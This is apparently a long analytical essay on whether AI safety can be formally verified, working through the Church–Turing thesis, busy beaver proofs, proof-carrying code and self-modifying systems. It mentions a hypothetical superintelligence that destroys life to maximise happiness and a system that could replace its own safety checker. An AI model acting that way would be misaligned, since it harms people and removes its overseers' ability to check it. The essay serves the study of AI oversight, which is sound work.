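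It is also a theorem that no ordinary computer without random numbers can solve NEXP-hard problems in polynomial time. Nobody has proved the same for quantum computers, or even for ordinary computers that use random numbers, though hardly anyone expects either kind to solve these problems in polynomial time.

For NP-complete problems, which are the most relevant in practice, there is no proof that even ordinary computers can't solve them efficiently. The best general quantum method is Lov Grover's search algorithm, which finds one item among N possibilities in about √N steps. For a network with 300 units, searching 2³⁰⁰ patterns would still take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, which is more than 10⁴⁵. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that a quantum computer cannot do substantially better if it can only test one possibility after another. To do better, it would have to exploit the problem's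 structure, and nobody knows how to do this for NP-complete problems in general.

Quantum computers would therefore probably not make full verification fast, but the evidence for this is years of failed attempts to find fast algorithms. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of an AI system is co-NP-complete even when some error is allowed. If so, allowing error would not remove the worst-case difficulty, but such a claim depends on the same unproved assumptions about how fast algorithms can be.

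### Agents that interact and evolve

The computer scientist Peter Wegner thought Turing machines were the wrong model for systems that interact with the outside world. A Turing machine receives all its input before it starts, whereas a program that drives a car keeps receiving input, some of which depends on what the car has just done. In 1997 Wegner argued that this kind of interaction is more powerful than algorithms. He and Dina Goldin later accepted the original Church–Turing thesis as a claim about calculating functions, but rejected the stronger claim that a Turing machine can do whatever a computer can.

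Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann added that systems such as the internet evolve, because people change their hardware and software in ways that no fixed program determines. They compared such a system to a Turing machine with "advice", which receives one extra hint for each length of input. The hints do not have to be computable, so even short ones can let the machine solve the halting problem. For example, suppose the hint for length n is the number of programs of that length that halt. The machine can run all programs of that length side by side until that many have halted, and the rest never will.

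The obvious reply is that any power beyond a Turing machine's comes from the hints. Martin Davis's objection to hypercomputers that start from uncomputable quantities applies here too. If engineers upgraded an AI system every year and the upgrades happened to encode answers to halting problems, the system could give those answers, but someone would have had to find them first. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's result describes what an evolving system could do with suitable upgrades, but it gives no reason to think anyone could supply them.

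Without uncomputable help, interaction does not go beyond Turing machines in this way. If the program is fixed, one can treat each round as a separate calculation, as Boker and Dershowitz suggest, and a Turing machine given the same past inputs can compute the same next action. Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen replied to Wegner in 1998 that he was using "computability" in a different sense, and that the thesis still holds in the usual sense. In 2007, Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson contested similar claims by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach.

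Wegner was right that driving a car is not the same as calculating a function, but this affects what a verifier should check more than whether the check is possible. For an interactive system, the verifier should check that the system stays safe whatever its surroundings do. Engineers already write such requirements in temporal logic, which can express statements like "every request eventually gets an answer". If the system has finitely many states, a computer can decide whether it meets such a requirement, although Großmann notes that the general problem is PSPACE-complete.

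Evolving systems cause a more practical difficulty. Even a perfect verifier could check only the program it was given, which may not include next year's upgrade.

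## From all programs to one program

Step 4, which concludes that a given AI system cannot be verified, fails whether or not the Church–Turing thesis is true. For any single system, either a machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. If steps 1 to 3 are true, every sound verifier fails to certify some safe system, but that system can differ from one verifier to another, so it doesn't follow that there is a safe system that no sound verifier can certify.

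The two trivial machines are useless to an auditor who doesn't know which of them is right. She needs a reason to believe that the system is safe, and a proof would give her one. Verifying a single system therefore depends on whether anyone can find a proof, and undecidability over a whole class of programs has little bearing on that.

### The Cambridge reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, raised this objection a month after Alfonseca and colleagues published their article. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares predicting what programs will do to proving mathematical statements. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but anyone can predict a program that prints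 "I am not dangerous" and stops. Researchers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replied that engineers could build one that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate.

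Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They say formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They think it cannot help with a superintelligence, which would be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The point about the language is weak, since many of the programs one can write in a Turing-complete language are simple. The point about inputs is better, because a proof has to cover every situation the system might meet. But a general argument can cover infinitely many situations, for example by showing that no instruction in the program can open the valve.

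Mathematicians have found tiny programs that nobody designed and whose outcome nobody can yet prove, so CSER goes too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Neural networks are also found by search during training rather than written line by line. Engineers' success in reasoning about their own code is therefore only limited evidence that they could do the same for a trained network.

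### The fifth busy beaver value

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver, a puzzle Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to show how hard containment would be in practice. In one version, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. No Turing machine can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could tell whether any such n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt.

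In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required showing that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. Allen Brady, who had determined the four-state record, S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. Alfonseca and colleagues pointed to about 40 machines that people believed, without proof, would run forever. They accepted that the problem is solvable for any given number of states n, but noted that the method has to become more complex without limit as n grows.

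In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that S(5) is indeed 47,176,870. They belong to bbchallenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of its contributors have no academic post.

There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine, but many of the tables differ only in rules that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table. It runs the machine until the machine reaches a missing rule, creates a new machine for each way of filling in that rule, and repeats the process with each. It also keeps only one of any group of machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

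Each machine then goes through a series of "deciders", programs that either prove whether it halts or stop without an answer. Most of them look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning that a step from any member leads to another member. For example, suppose that whenever a machine in state A reads a blank, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in A. Take all the configurations in which the machine is in state A with only blanks under and to the right of its head. The starting configuration, with a blank tape, is in this set, and each step leads to another member, which proves that the machine never halts without our having to follow the run.

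A decider of this kind is a sound verifier for the property "never halts", which has the same Π₁ form as "never opens the valve". Each decider misses some machines, so the collaboration kept adding deciders until only 13 machines were left, then wrote a separate proof for each. One of these machines, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one at a time. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

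In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released the complete proof in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Coq checks the enumeration, the deciders and the 13 separate proofs in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions. By contrast, Brady had settled the last four-state machines in 1983 by studying long printouts until he was satisfied that none would stop.

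Each of the machines that Alfonseca and colleagues cited now has a proof showing whether it halts, although each is a program with unlimited memory in a Turing-complete language. The undecidability of the halting problem didn't prevent these proofs, but it meant that no existing method was guaranteed to work, and the last few dozen machines took about twenty years to settle.

### What remains out of reach at six states

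The same enumeration gives about 33 billion six-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues reported that about 1,214 were still unsettled in 2025. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 1,094 for August 2026.

Even a six-state machine that halts may run too long for anyone to see it stop. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the current record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower of 10↑↑8 tens, and the record exceeds a tower of 10↑↑10↑↑8 tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in ordinary notation.

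Other machines are hard for a different reason. Whether one called Antihydra halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8. If a number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in coin tosses, the chance of it ever halting, given the sequence so far, is less than 1 in 10 to the power 224 million. But nobody has proved that it runs forever, and the rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd ones with 3x + 1.

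An auditor would probably be very happy with odds like these for a reactor, so assurance does not always require a proof. But she would still have to trust the comparison with coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably never does.

Dos Santos and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, applied an AI system based on the company's Gemini models to the unsettled machines. The system uses a machine's run to propose a compact set of rules for the machine's behavior, then proves in Lean, another proof assistant, that the rules are exact. It found such rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. Each proof reduces the question of whether the machine halts to an arithmetic problem that remains open. Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative that any of these six-state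 problems lies near the limit of what standard set theory can prove.

A program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. No one has yet determined whether Antihydra, a Turing machine with only six states, halts, but the far larger operating system that CSER mentions has been formally verified. These examples weaken Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that it is reasonable to assume a superintelligence would be harder to check than a busy beaver because it would have far more states.

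### Designing a program together with its proof

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it follows the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient runs a small program to check the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The recipient rejects any program without a valid proof, so this verifier is sound, though it also rejects safe programs that lack one.

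The supplier can also change the program until a proof succeeds, and has good reason to avoid purpose-built programs like those in the proof of Rice's theorem.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to AI. The proposal combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that gives a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. Parts of this approach already exist on a small scale. For instance, researchers have certified small image-recognition networks. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) describes a framework called Hermes, in which participants attach short proofs that their outputs meet agreed constraints.

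Formal proofs are slow to write by hand, but AI systems are getting better at writing them. In 2025, Blanchard and colleagues reported that AI systems had proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the formal proof of S(4). On 9 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 22 new Lean proofs, made with the AI systems GPT6 and Aristotle, about machines with two states and five symbols. Pending independent checks, these proofs reduced the number of unsettled machines of that size from 59 to 37. By 3 November, BusyBeaverWiki had recorded that mxdys confirmed the shorter list in Rocq. Dos Santos and colleagues mention a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a recent milestone in AI-driven mathematics.

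These results are about mathematics, and proving something about a large language model would be a different kind of task. But they are somewhat encouraging for auditors, because a proof checker rejects a bad step whoever wrote it. An auditor could therefore accept a proof from an AI system she doesn't trust, even a proof about that system itself. She would still have to make sure that the checker is reliable and that the proof establishes what she wanted to know.

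### When a fixed proof system is too weak

Some limits do apply to single programs. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms for mathematics. Suppose a program goes through all the proofs in ZF and opens the valve if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the program never opens the valve, but ZF cannot prove that it never does. Such a proof would amount to ZF proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

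Such a program can be small. According to Blanchard and colleagues, there is a 748-state Turing machine that halts only if ZF is inconsistent, so nobody can prove the value of S(748) in ZF. They also mention versions with 636 and 432 states, which had not yet been verified. theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the record "seems to be" 549 states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that even the value of S(20) cannot be proved in ZF.

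This limit depends on the proof system. Someone who believes that ZF is consistent can add that belief as an axiom, and the proof that the valve stays shut is then immediate. But the stronger system, if consistent, will be unable to verify some other safe program, and the auditor has to trust each added axiom. Gödel's disjunction leaves open whether some programs are beyond all human reasoning. In practice, a designer can usually avoid the problem by making a chemical plant's safety independent of whether set theory is consistent.

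### Hasan's complexity limit

Hasan claims to have found a more general limit, based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly require a program about as long as the digits themselves.

Hasan represents each case as a string that contains an input, the system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant cases make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length. Some compliant cases must then have very high complexity, because there are too few short programs to print them all. He concludes that any fixed, sound verifier fails to certify some compliant cases above a certain complexity.

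His proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose that, for arbitrarily large n, a sound formal theory T could prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n". We could then write a program that goes through T's proofs until it finds such a statement, and prints x. The program consists of a fixed part and a part of about log n bits that records n. For large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, so the complexity of x is not greater than n and the statement is false. Since T is sound, it proves no such statement once n is large enough.

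This shows that T cannot prove that x is very complex, but T may still be able to prove that x complies. Suppose the policy requires only that the first bit of the output be 0. About half of all possible outputs comply, including extremely complex ones, and a verifier can certify every compliant case by reading one bit. Hasan's corollary leaves out the condition about complexity, so it doesn't follow from his theorem, and for this policy it is false.

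The corollary does hold for some policies. If the input is a program and the policy requires the system to state correctly whether that program halts, any sound verifier misses infinitely many compliant cases. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given bound, so some of the missed cases must lie above it. But the verifier misses them because the halting problem is undecidable, not because they are complex. Hasan's examples, such as keeping a minimum stopping distance, seem closer to the policy about the first bit, since one can usually calculate whether a given decision keeps that distance in a given scene.

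Each of Hasan's cases is also a single output for a single input, so a limit on cases would not show that any whole system is unverifiable. He recommends attaching a proof to each case. But by his definition, a verifier can certify a case if T contains a proof of compliance. If T contains no such proof, the system can attach one only by using a stronger theory.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

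A proof about today's program may not apply to tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance if a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. He represents self-modification by a computable rule, Φ, which takes the text of any program and always returns the text of its next version. As in his other results, safety depends only on the function that a program computes. He assumes that:

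- if two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions;
- a program that never answers is unsafe, and Φ turns it into another unsafe program;
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these assumptions, no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves that program's safety status unchanged. The first assumption makes "status unchanged" an extensional property. The program that never answers has this property and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so it is non-trivial and Rice's theorem applies.

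Many realistic updates don't satisfy the first assumption. An edit changes a program's text, so two programs that behave identically may behave differently after the same edit.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide, for a program *already known to be safe*, whether its next version will be safe. His own example shows that this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a version that answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The theorem holds in this example only because we may not know whether the current version is safe.

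A different rule does support his conclusion. Under this rule, the next version ignores its input, goes through the old version's answers to 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the answer 1, and then stops. The rule satisfies all three assumptions. If the old version always answers, the new one always answers if and only if the old one answers 1 for some input. No Turing machine can decide, for every program that always answers, whether it ever answers 1, just as none can decide whether such a program ever outputs the forbidden string. Knowing that the current version is safe is therefore not always enough to decide whether the next one is.

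This is still a result about all programs. One could also require a system to prove that each change is safe before making it, and have a fixed checker examine the proof. If the proof fails, the system keeps its current version. If the first version is safe, the proof system is sound and the checker stays in place, every later version is safe too. The third assumption then fails, because no permitted change turns a safe program into an unsafe one.

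Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict which changes a system can make, but says that this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. He also points out that a system that must prove its actions safe cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Both drawbacks are real and apply to any sound verifier.

However, he goes too far in claiming that a system can have a lasting certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes. A program that adds 1 to all its answers at every update computes a new function each time, but if it answered every input at the start, it always will. He also argues that re-checking after each change comes with no general guarantee of correctness. Although nobody can guarantee finding a proof, any proof that is found can be checked mechanically.

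A system that can replace its own checker faces a deeper difficulty. Suppose the next version will also accept changes based on proofs in a theory T. To prove that version safe, the current one would have to prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Take a program that T proves unsafe. T could then prove that no proof in T shows this program to be safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if T is consistent. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the checker outside the part the system can change and relying on their own reasons for trusting T.

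### From a proved specification to safety in the world

A proof shows only that its formal statement is true. For the fifth busy beaver value, that statement and its definitions fit into 121 lines, and the machines exist only as mathematical objects. An AI system acts in the physical world, so an auditor also has to ask whether the formal statement describes that world correctly.

Suppose a car must keep a safe stopping distance from everything in its path. In Hasan's framework, the input is an encoding of the scene, including objects and their speeds. If the camera misses a cyclist, the encoding omits her, and the car's decision can comply with the policy for the encoded scene and still kill her. The proof of compliance would be correct despite the error in the encoding.

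The specification may also omit something that matters. A controller that provably never opens a valve could still let the plant overheat with the valve shut. Alfonseca and colleagues end their article with Norbert Wiener's account of "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. They also give the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that is told to maximise happiness and might decide that the most efficient way is to destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts. A proof that the system maximises happiness in this sense would not rule out that outcome.

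The impossibility proofs can assume a correct judge of harm or leave "harm" undefined, but a designer who wants to prove a system safe has to define it. A narrow requirement, such as "this program never writes to that file", is fairly easy to state and review. "Never harms anyone" would need a far longer definition, and a longer definition is more likely to contain mistakes that nobody notices.

Checking a specification against the world therefore takes experiments and experience as well as proof. Engineers can test whether the cameras detect cyclists at night or in heavy rain, and correct the model when the cameras miss them, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every condition that matters.

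## What would refute the argument under each reading of the thesis

Suppose a company sells a sealed device that checks control programs for chemical plants. An auditor loads a program's text, and within a minute the device prints "safe" if the program never opens a certain valve, or "unsafe" if some input makes it do so. Auditors have tried the device on 10,000 programs whose safety they could determine themselves, and it has been right every time. The company claims the device will be right about every program.

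If the device is an ordinary computer, the claim is false, because someone could write a program that runs the device's code on the program's own source code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

But if the company's claim is true, then step 2, that no verifier can do what no Turing machine can, is false. Whether the Church–Turing thesis is also false depends on how one reads it.

### If the thesis is a definition

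If "effective method" means a method that a Turing machine can carry out, neither the device nor anything else could be a counterexample to the thesis. But then the claim that no effective method decides safety gives an auditor no reason to doubt the device. To conclude that no verifier decides safety, the argument needs a separate premise about what physical devices can do, and the device makes that premise false.

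If the thesis is a definition, ninety years without a counterexample also don't support it, because no counterexample was possible. Smith makes a related point about Anne Troelstra's theorem on formal versions of the thesis. The philosopher Leon Horsten had presented the theorem as weak evidence for the thesis. Smith doubts that anyone would have lost confidence in the thesis if the result had not held, so he does not see how the theorem can add any.

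A change of definition can even make step 1 false without helping anyone verify a system. Boker and Dershowitz describe a view on which the output of a Turing machine that runs forever is whatever its tape eventually settles on. In this sense, an ordinary machine can decide safety. It writes "safe", searches for an input that opens the valve, and changes the verdict to "unsafe" if it finds one. The final verdict is always correct, but an auditor could never certify a "safe" verdict, because the machine might still change it.

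### If the thesis has a proof

The proofs of the thesis are about people who calculate by rote, or about algorithms that work in separate, limited steps. If these proofs are sound, the device works in some other way. Its success would not refute the proofs, but it would show that verification need not consist of following rules.

To refute the thesis, a critic would have to find a false axiom, but that wouldn't be enough, because the thesis may still be true and have another proof. Something similar happened with Gandy's theorem about machines. Critics objected that quantum physics violates two of his principles, that a finite set can describe each state and that only nearby parts affect each other. Boker and Dershowitz report that Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek then extended the theorem to quantum systems by using different assumptions, such as that any measurement has only finitely many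 possible outcomes.

Gurevich, who proved the thesis with Dershowitz in 2008, has given a talk called *Church-Turing Thesis Cannot Possibly Be True*. The title conflicts with the proof less than it seems to, because the proof covers only sequential algorithms. Gurevich says these were the only algorithms anyone had in the 1930s, and he asks whether the thesis also holds for newer kinds, such as parallel, quantum and learning algorithms. Someone who called the sealed device an "algorithm" in this wider sense could say the thesis was false without contradicting the 2008 proof.

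### If the thesis is about human calculators

On this reading, only a new effective method would refute the thesis. According to Boker and Dershowitz, someone would have to find a function that no Turing machine can compute, and make a convincing case that an ideal person, who never dies, tires or makes mistakes, could compute it with pencil and paper by following instructions fixed in advance. They quote a textbook's observation that such a method would be odd, since nobody could program it on any existing computer. Its instructions would still be exact enough for a person to follow without thinking.

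The auditor's instructions to load the program, press the button and copy down the verdict are not an effective method. Following them takes no insight, but it does take the device, and an effective method may use only pencil and paper.

Writers on the thesis disagree about whether anyone could refute it, even in principle. Boker and Dershowitz note that if nobody can prove anything about an informal notion like "effective", nobody can prove that a particular method is effective, so the thesis could be neither proved nor refuted. They think the more common view is that a refutation needs only one counterexample that people recognise as effective, whereas a proof has to cover every method that anyone could devise. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* compares the thesis to a law of physics, which evidence can support or refute but never completely prove.

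Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, adds that the thesis concerns which functions people can compute (the reference of "computable"), not what the word means (its sense). A new theory of what computing is would therefore refute the thesis only if it also produced a function that people can calculate by rote and Turing machines cannot.

A harder case is a team of auditors who invent a new method for each difficult program and never get stuck. Turing considered something similar in 1936. After defining a number whose digits no machine can compute, he remarked that people might still calculate as many of its digits as they liked if they kept finding essentially new methods. Kalmár would have called this effective calculation, because he did not require one method to work for every input. The usual reading does require this, so on that reading the thesis does not cover the team.

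*Human-Effective Computability* examines a notion that Kreisel outlined in 1972. Roughly, a function is computable in this sense if, for any input, someone can find the value and prove that it is correct. One could state a different thesis, that Turing machines can compute every such function, and human insight could refute it.

### Bringsjord's attempts at a counterexample

In *On the Provability, Veracity, and AI-Relevance of the Church–Turing Thesis*, Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2006) maintain that nobody can prove the thesis and that it is false. According to Smith, their case against a proof assumes that only a proof in a formal system or empirical evidence can support the thesis. Smith replies that this leaves out informal proofs, such as the one about primitive recursive functions.

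Their counterexample is Bringsjord's claim about interesting stories. A story is a finite text, so one can give each story a number, and whether a story is interesting becomes a yes-or-no question about numbers. Bringsjord argues that no Turing machine can answer this question, because the set of interesting stories is "productive". That is, given any machine that lists only interesting stories, one can mechanically find another interesting story missing from its list. Yet he thinks any normal person can answer the question, and he and Arkoudas invite readers to try.

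Smith doubts that the idea of an interesting story is definite enough for the question always to have an answer. Even if it is, readers may be answering it by insight, which the thesis does not cover. Step 2 would then be false as a general claim, because those readers would be doing something no Turing machine can do. But their ability to judge stories would not help anyone find out whether a program opens a valve.

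Bringsjord and his colleagues also use the busy beaver problem to argue that humanity can do more than any Turing machine. They reason that if people are clever enough to find one value of the busy beaver function, they will eventually be clever enough to find the next, even if it takes a billion years. No Turing machine can compute all the values. Bringsjord himself lists an objection that compares this reasoning to concluding from the steady fall of the 100-metre record that someone will eventually run the race in no time.

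That objection seems right, because six-state machines have proved much harder than five-state ones. Even if people did find every value, they might need a new method for each, and then the thesis about effective methods would not be refuted. Boker and Dershowitz classify the argument as an attack on the physical thesis, because it relies on some unknown power of the brain.

Smith also mentions Bringsjord and Arkoudas's claim that people complete infinitely many steps when they understand a picture showing that 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on approach zero. A simpler explanation is that people grasp one finite argument. However small a positive number you choose, repeated halving eventually gives a term below it, and every later term is smaller still.

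Bringsjord has kept to both of his claims. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, which he wrote with Sundar G., raises three objections to Smith's squeezing argument. *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* explains why he thinks the question matters to AI, which has always assumed that human thought is a kind of computation. If people can do more than Turing machines, no ordinary program can match everything they do. On the podcast Multiverses, he argued that people have grasped problems that machines cannot.

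If he is right, human auditors have an advantage over every AI system that runs on an ordinary computer. But interesting stories and the first few busy beaver values give little reason to think that this advantage extends to the halting problem.

### If the thesis is about physical devices

The sealed device would directly refute the physical Church–Turing thesis if someone could establish what it does. Its perfect record is not enough to establish this, because a very good theorem-proving program could have the same record. Leshem (2018) proves a strong version of this point in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*.

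Suppose an inspector numbers all programs and reads the device's verdicts on them in order, as an endless row of 0s and 1s. After each verdict, she writes down whether she now believes the device is always right. She never has to be certain, and she may change her mind as often as she likes. Leshem requires only that she eventually settle on "yes" if the whole row is correct and on "no" if it is not. He proves that no computable procedure can do this when no Turing machine can print the correct row, as is the case here.

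If such a procedure existed, it would output "yes" every time after some point, for example the 500th verdict, when reading the correct row, and "no" at least once after that point when reading any other row. A Turing machine could then work out the correct row by going through longer and longer finite rows and discarding each one that makes the procedure output "no" after the 500th verdict. Eventually all the remaining rows would agree on the first digit, then on the second, and so on. But no Turing machine can print the correct row, so the procedure does not exist.

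Leshem thinks this has serious consequences for whether one could falsify a physical theory that implies such a device exists. But such theories may still be testable, because the theorem applies only to an inspector who judges the device by its outputs, not to physicists who test the theory behind it.

Some devices would refute the physical thesis only on a very literal reading. Boker and Dershowitz describe one that anyone could build from a coin and a notebook. When someone gives it a new number, it tosses the coin, writes down the result and returns it as the answer. If it gets the same number again, it looks up the old answer. With endless time and paper, this device would compute a definite function, and the chance that any Turing machine computes the same one is zero. Boker and Dershowitz give reasons not to count it, including that an exact copy of the device would compute a different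 function. Whether or not it counts, an auditor who used it to check programs could expect it to give the wrong answer for about half of them.

The physicist Tien Kieu has proposed a more useful device, a quantum process that would determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No Turing machine can do this for every equation. His critics doubt that the process would reach the required solution. If it did, it would refute the physical thesis.

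### Six candidate refutations

The table shows which step of the argument would fail under each reading of the thesis. In the table, step 2 is a claim about every possible verifier. The first three candidates are right about every program, and they check ordinary programs that cannot use the same powers.

| Candidate | A definition | Proved for rule-following | A hypothesis about human calculators | The physical thesis |
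|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hypercomputer | Step 2. It uses no "effective method", so the definition stands. | Step 2. It does not follow rules in the relevant sense, so the proof stands. | Step 2. Nobody works out the verdicts by hand, so the hypothesis stands. | Step 2. The physical thesis is false. |
| A new effective method | Step 2. The definition no longer fits what people can do by rote. | Step 2. At least one axiom is false. | Step 2. The hypothesis is false. | Step 2. A person with a pencil is a physical system, so the physical thesis is false. |
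| Reliable human insight | Step 2. Insight is not an effective method, so the definition stands. | Step 2. The axioms do not cover insight, so the proof stands. | Step 2. The hypothesis covers only work by rote, so it stands. | Step 2. The physical thesis is false if the insight comes from the brain. |
| A verified individual system | Step 4. The system has a proof, which no definition can rule out. | Step 4. A person can check the system's proof by following rules. | Step 4. Checking the proof by hand takes no new method. | Step 4. An ordinary computer can check the proof. |
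| An AI system with finite memory | Step 3. A Turing machine can decide safety for systems of this size. | Step 3. Following rules is enough, given time. | Step 3. An ideal clerk could go through every state. | Step 3. The check needs no exotic device, though it may take too long. |
| A fast quantum verifier | None. A Turing machine can compute the same verdicts. | None. A person could reach the same verdicts by rote, but slowly. | None. The gain is in speed. | None. The verifier threatens only the extended thesis. |

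Of the candidates, only a new effective method would count against the thesis on every reading. A hypercomputer would make step 2 fail on every reading, but whether the thesis would also fail depends on the reading. The choice of reading makes no difference to how the last three candidates affect the argument.

The entry for human insight depends on where the insight comes from. Penrose argues that people can recognise that certain programs never halt, but Boker and Dershowitz point out that he does not claim to know how they do it. His argument counts against the physical thesis if they use some quantum process in the brain, as he has speculated, and against the thesis about effective methods if they apply mathematics that any undergraduate can learn.

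The table omits some early critics' objection that Turing's definition was too generous. If they were right, the two-way form of the thesis would be false, but the case against full verification would be stronger.

### Refuting the argument and refuting its conclusion

Refuting an argument only requires showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow, so the conclusion may still be true. The coin and notebook arguably make step 2 false, and so would readers with an uncomputable taste in stories, but neither would make full verification more feasible. If the physical thesis turned out to be merely unsupported, it would be an open question whether some device could verify every program.

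The argument also has two conclusions that people often confuse. One is that no verifier is right about every system in the class. To refute this for the class of all programs, someone would have to produce a verifier that is right about every program, like the sealed device. Since step 1 is a theorem, step 2 would then have to be false.

The other conclusion, step 4, is that a given AI system cannot be verified. A single verified system refutes this as a general claim but does not refute the first three steps.

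Someone could also give up step 3, because real systems have finite memory, and argue instead that nobody will ever have enough time to check a large one. This is a different argument, and it needs premises about how much computation checking requires.

Finally, suppose the engineers open the sealed device and find an excellent theorem-proving program. Auditors would probably still want to use it, but it would refute neither the argument nor the first conclusion, because it must fail on some program.

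### The certainty of a definition and the reach of a physical law

The different readings make it easy to commit a particular mistake, which is to defend the thesis as a definition and then use it as a law of physics. For example:

1. Whatever is computable, a Turing machine can compute.
2. No Turing machine can decide, for every AI system, whether it is safe.
3. So the safety of AI systems is not computable.
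4. So no device, however advanced, will ever be able to determine it for every system.

If "computable" means "computable by a Turing machine", the first line is certain, but the fourth does not follow from the third. If it means "computable by some physical device", the fourth line does follow, but the first is a claim about physics that could be false. The conclusion about all devices seems certain only because "computable" changes meaning partway through the argument.

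Something close to this happens in Alfonseca and colleagues' article. In the abstract, they attribute the impossibility of total containment to "fundamental limits inherent to computing itself", but their definition of "computable" does not support such a limit on checkers that are not programs.

The change of meaning can happen within a few words. *Church-Turing thesis*, a wiki page by Sevilla Molina and Rogstad on the forum LessWrong, states that every effectively computable function is Turing-computable, then restates this as a claim about every function that one can compute "by physical means". Smith finds the same change over a few pages of an essay by the philosopher Carol Cleland, who starts with effectively computable functions and later discusses functions computable by any means.

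Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* notes that the literature contains a great many such cases and that few accounts of the thesis distinguish between the possible claims. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland traces the confusion to a mistaken belief that Turing's 1936 paper set a limit on what any machine can compute. He argues that neither Turing nor Church claimed this.

Someone making the argument can show which reading they are using by saying whether the sealed device, if it worked, would prove the thesis false. If they say that nothing could prove it false, they are treating the thesis as a definition and must still give a reason to think that nobody can build the device. If they say that the device would, they need evidence from physics, because they can no longer treat the thesis as true by definition.

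Critics of the thesis can make the opposite mistake and treat evidence against the physical thesis as evidence against the claim about people with pencil and paper. If a computer near a black hole solved the halting problem, it would refute the physical thesis but not the pencil-and-paper claim, so a headline announcing the fall of the Church–Turing thesis would be misleading. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* judges the thesis partly by whether it fits modern computers and networks, which the pencil-and-paper claim does not cover.
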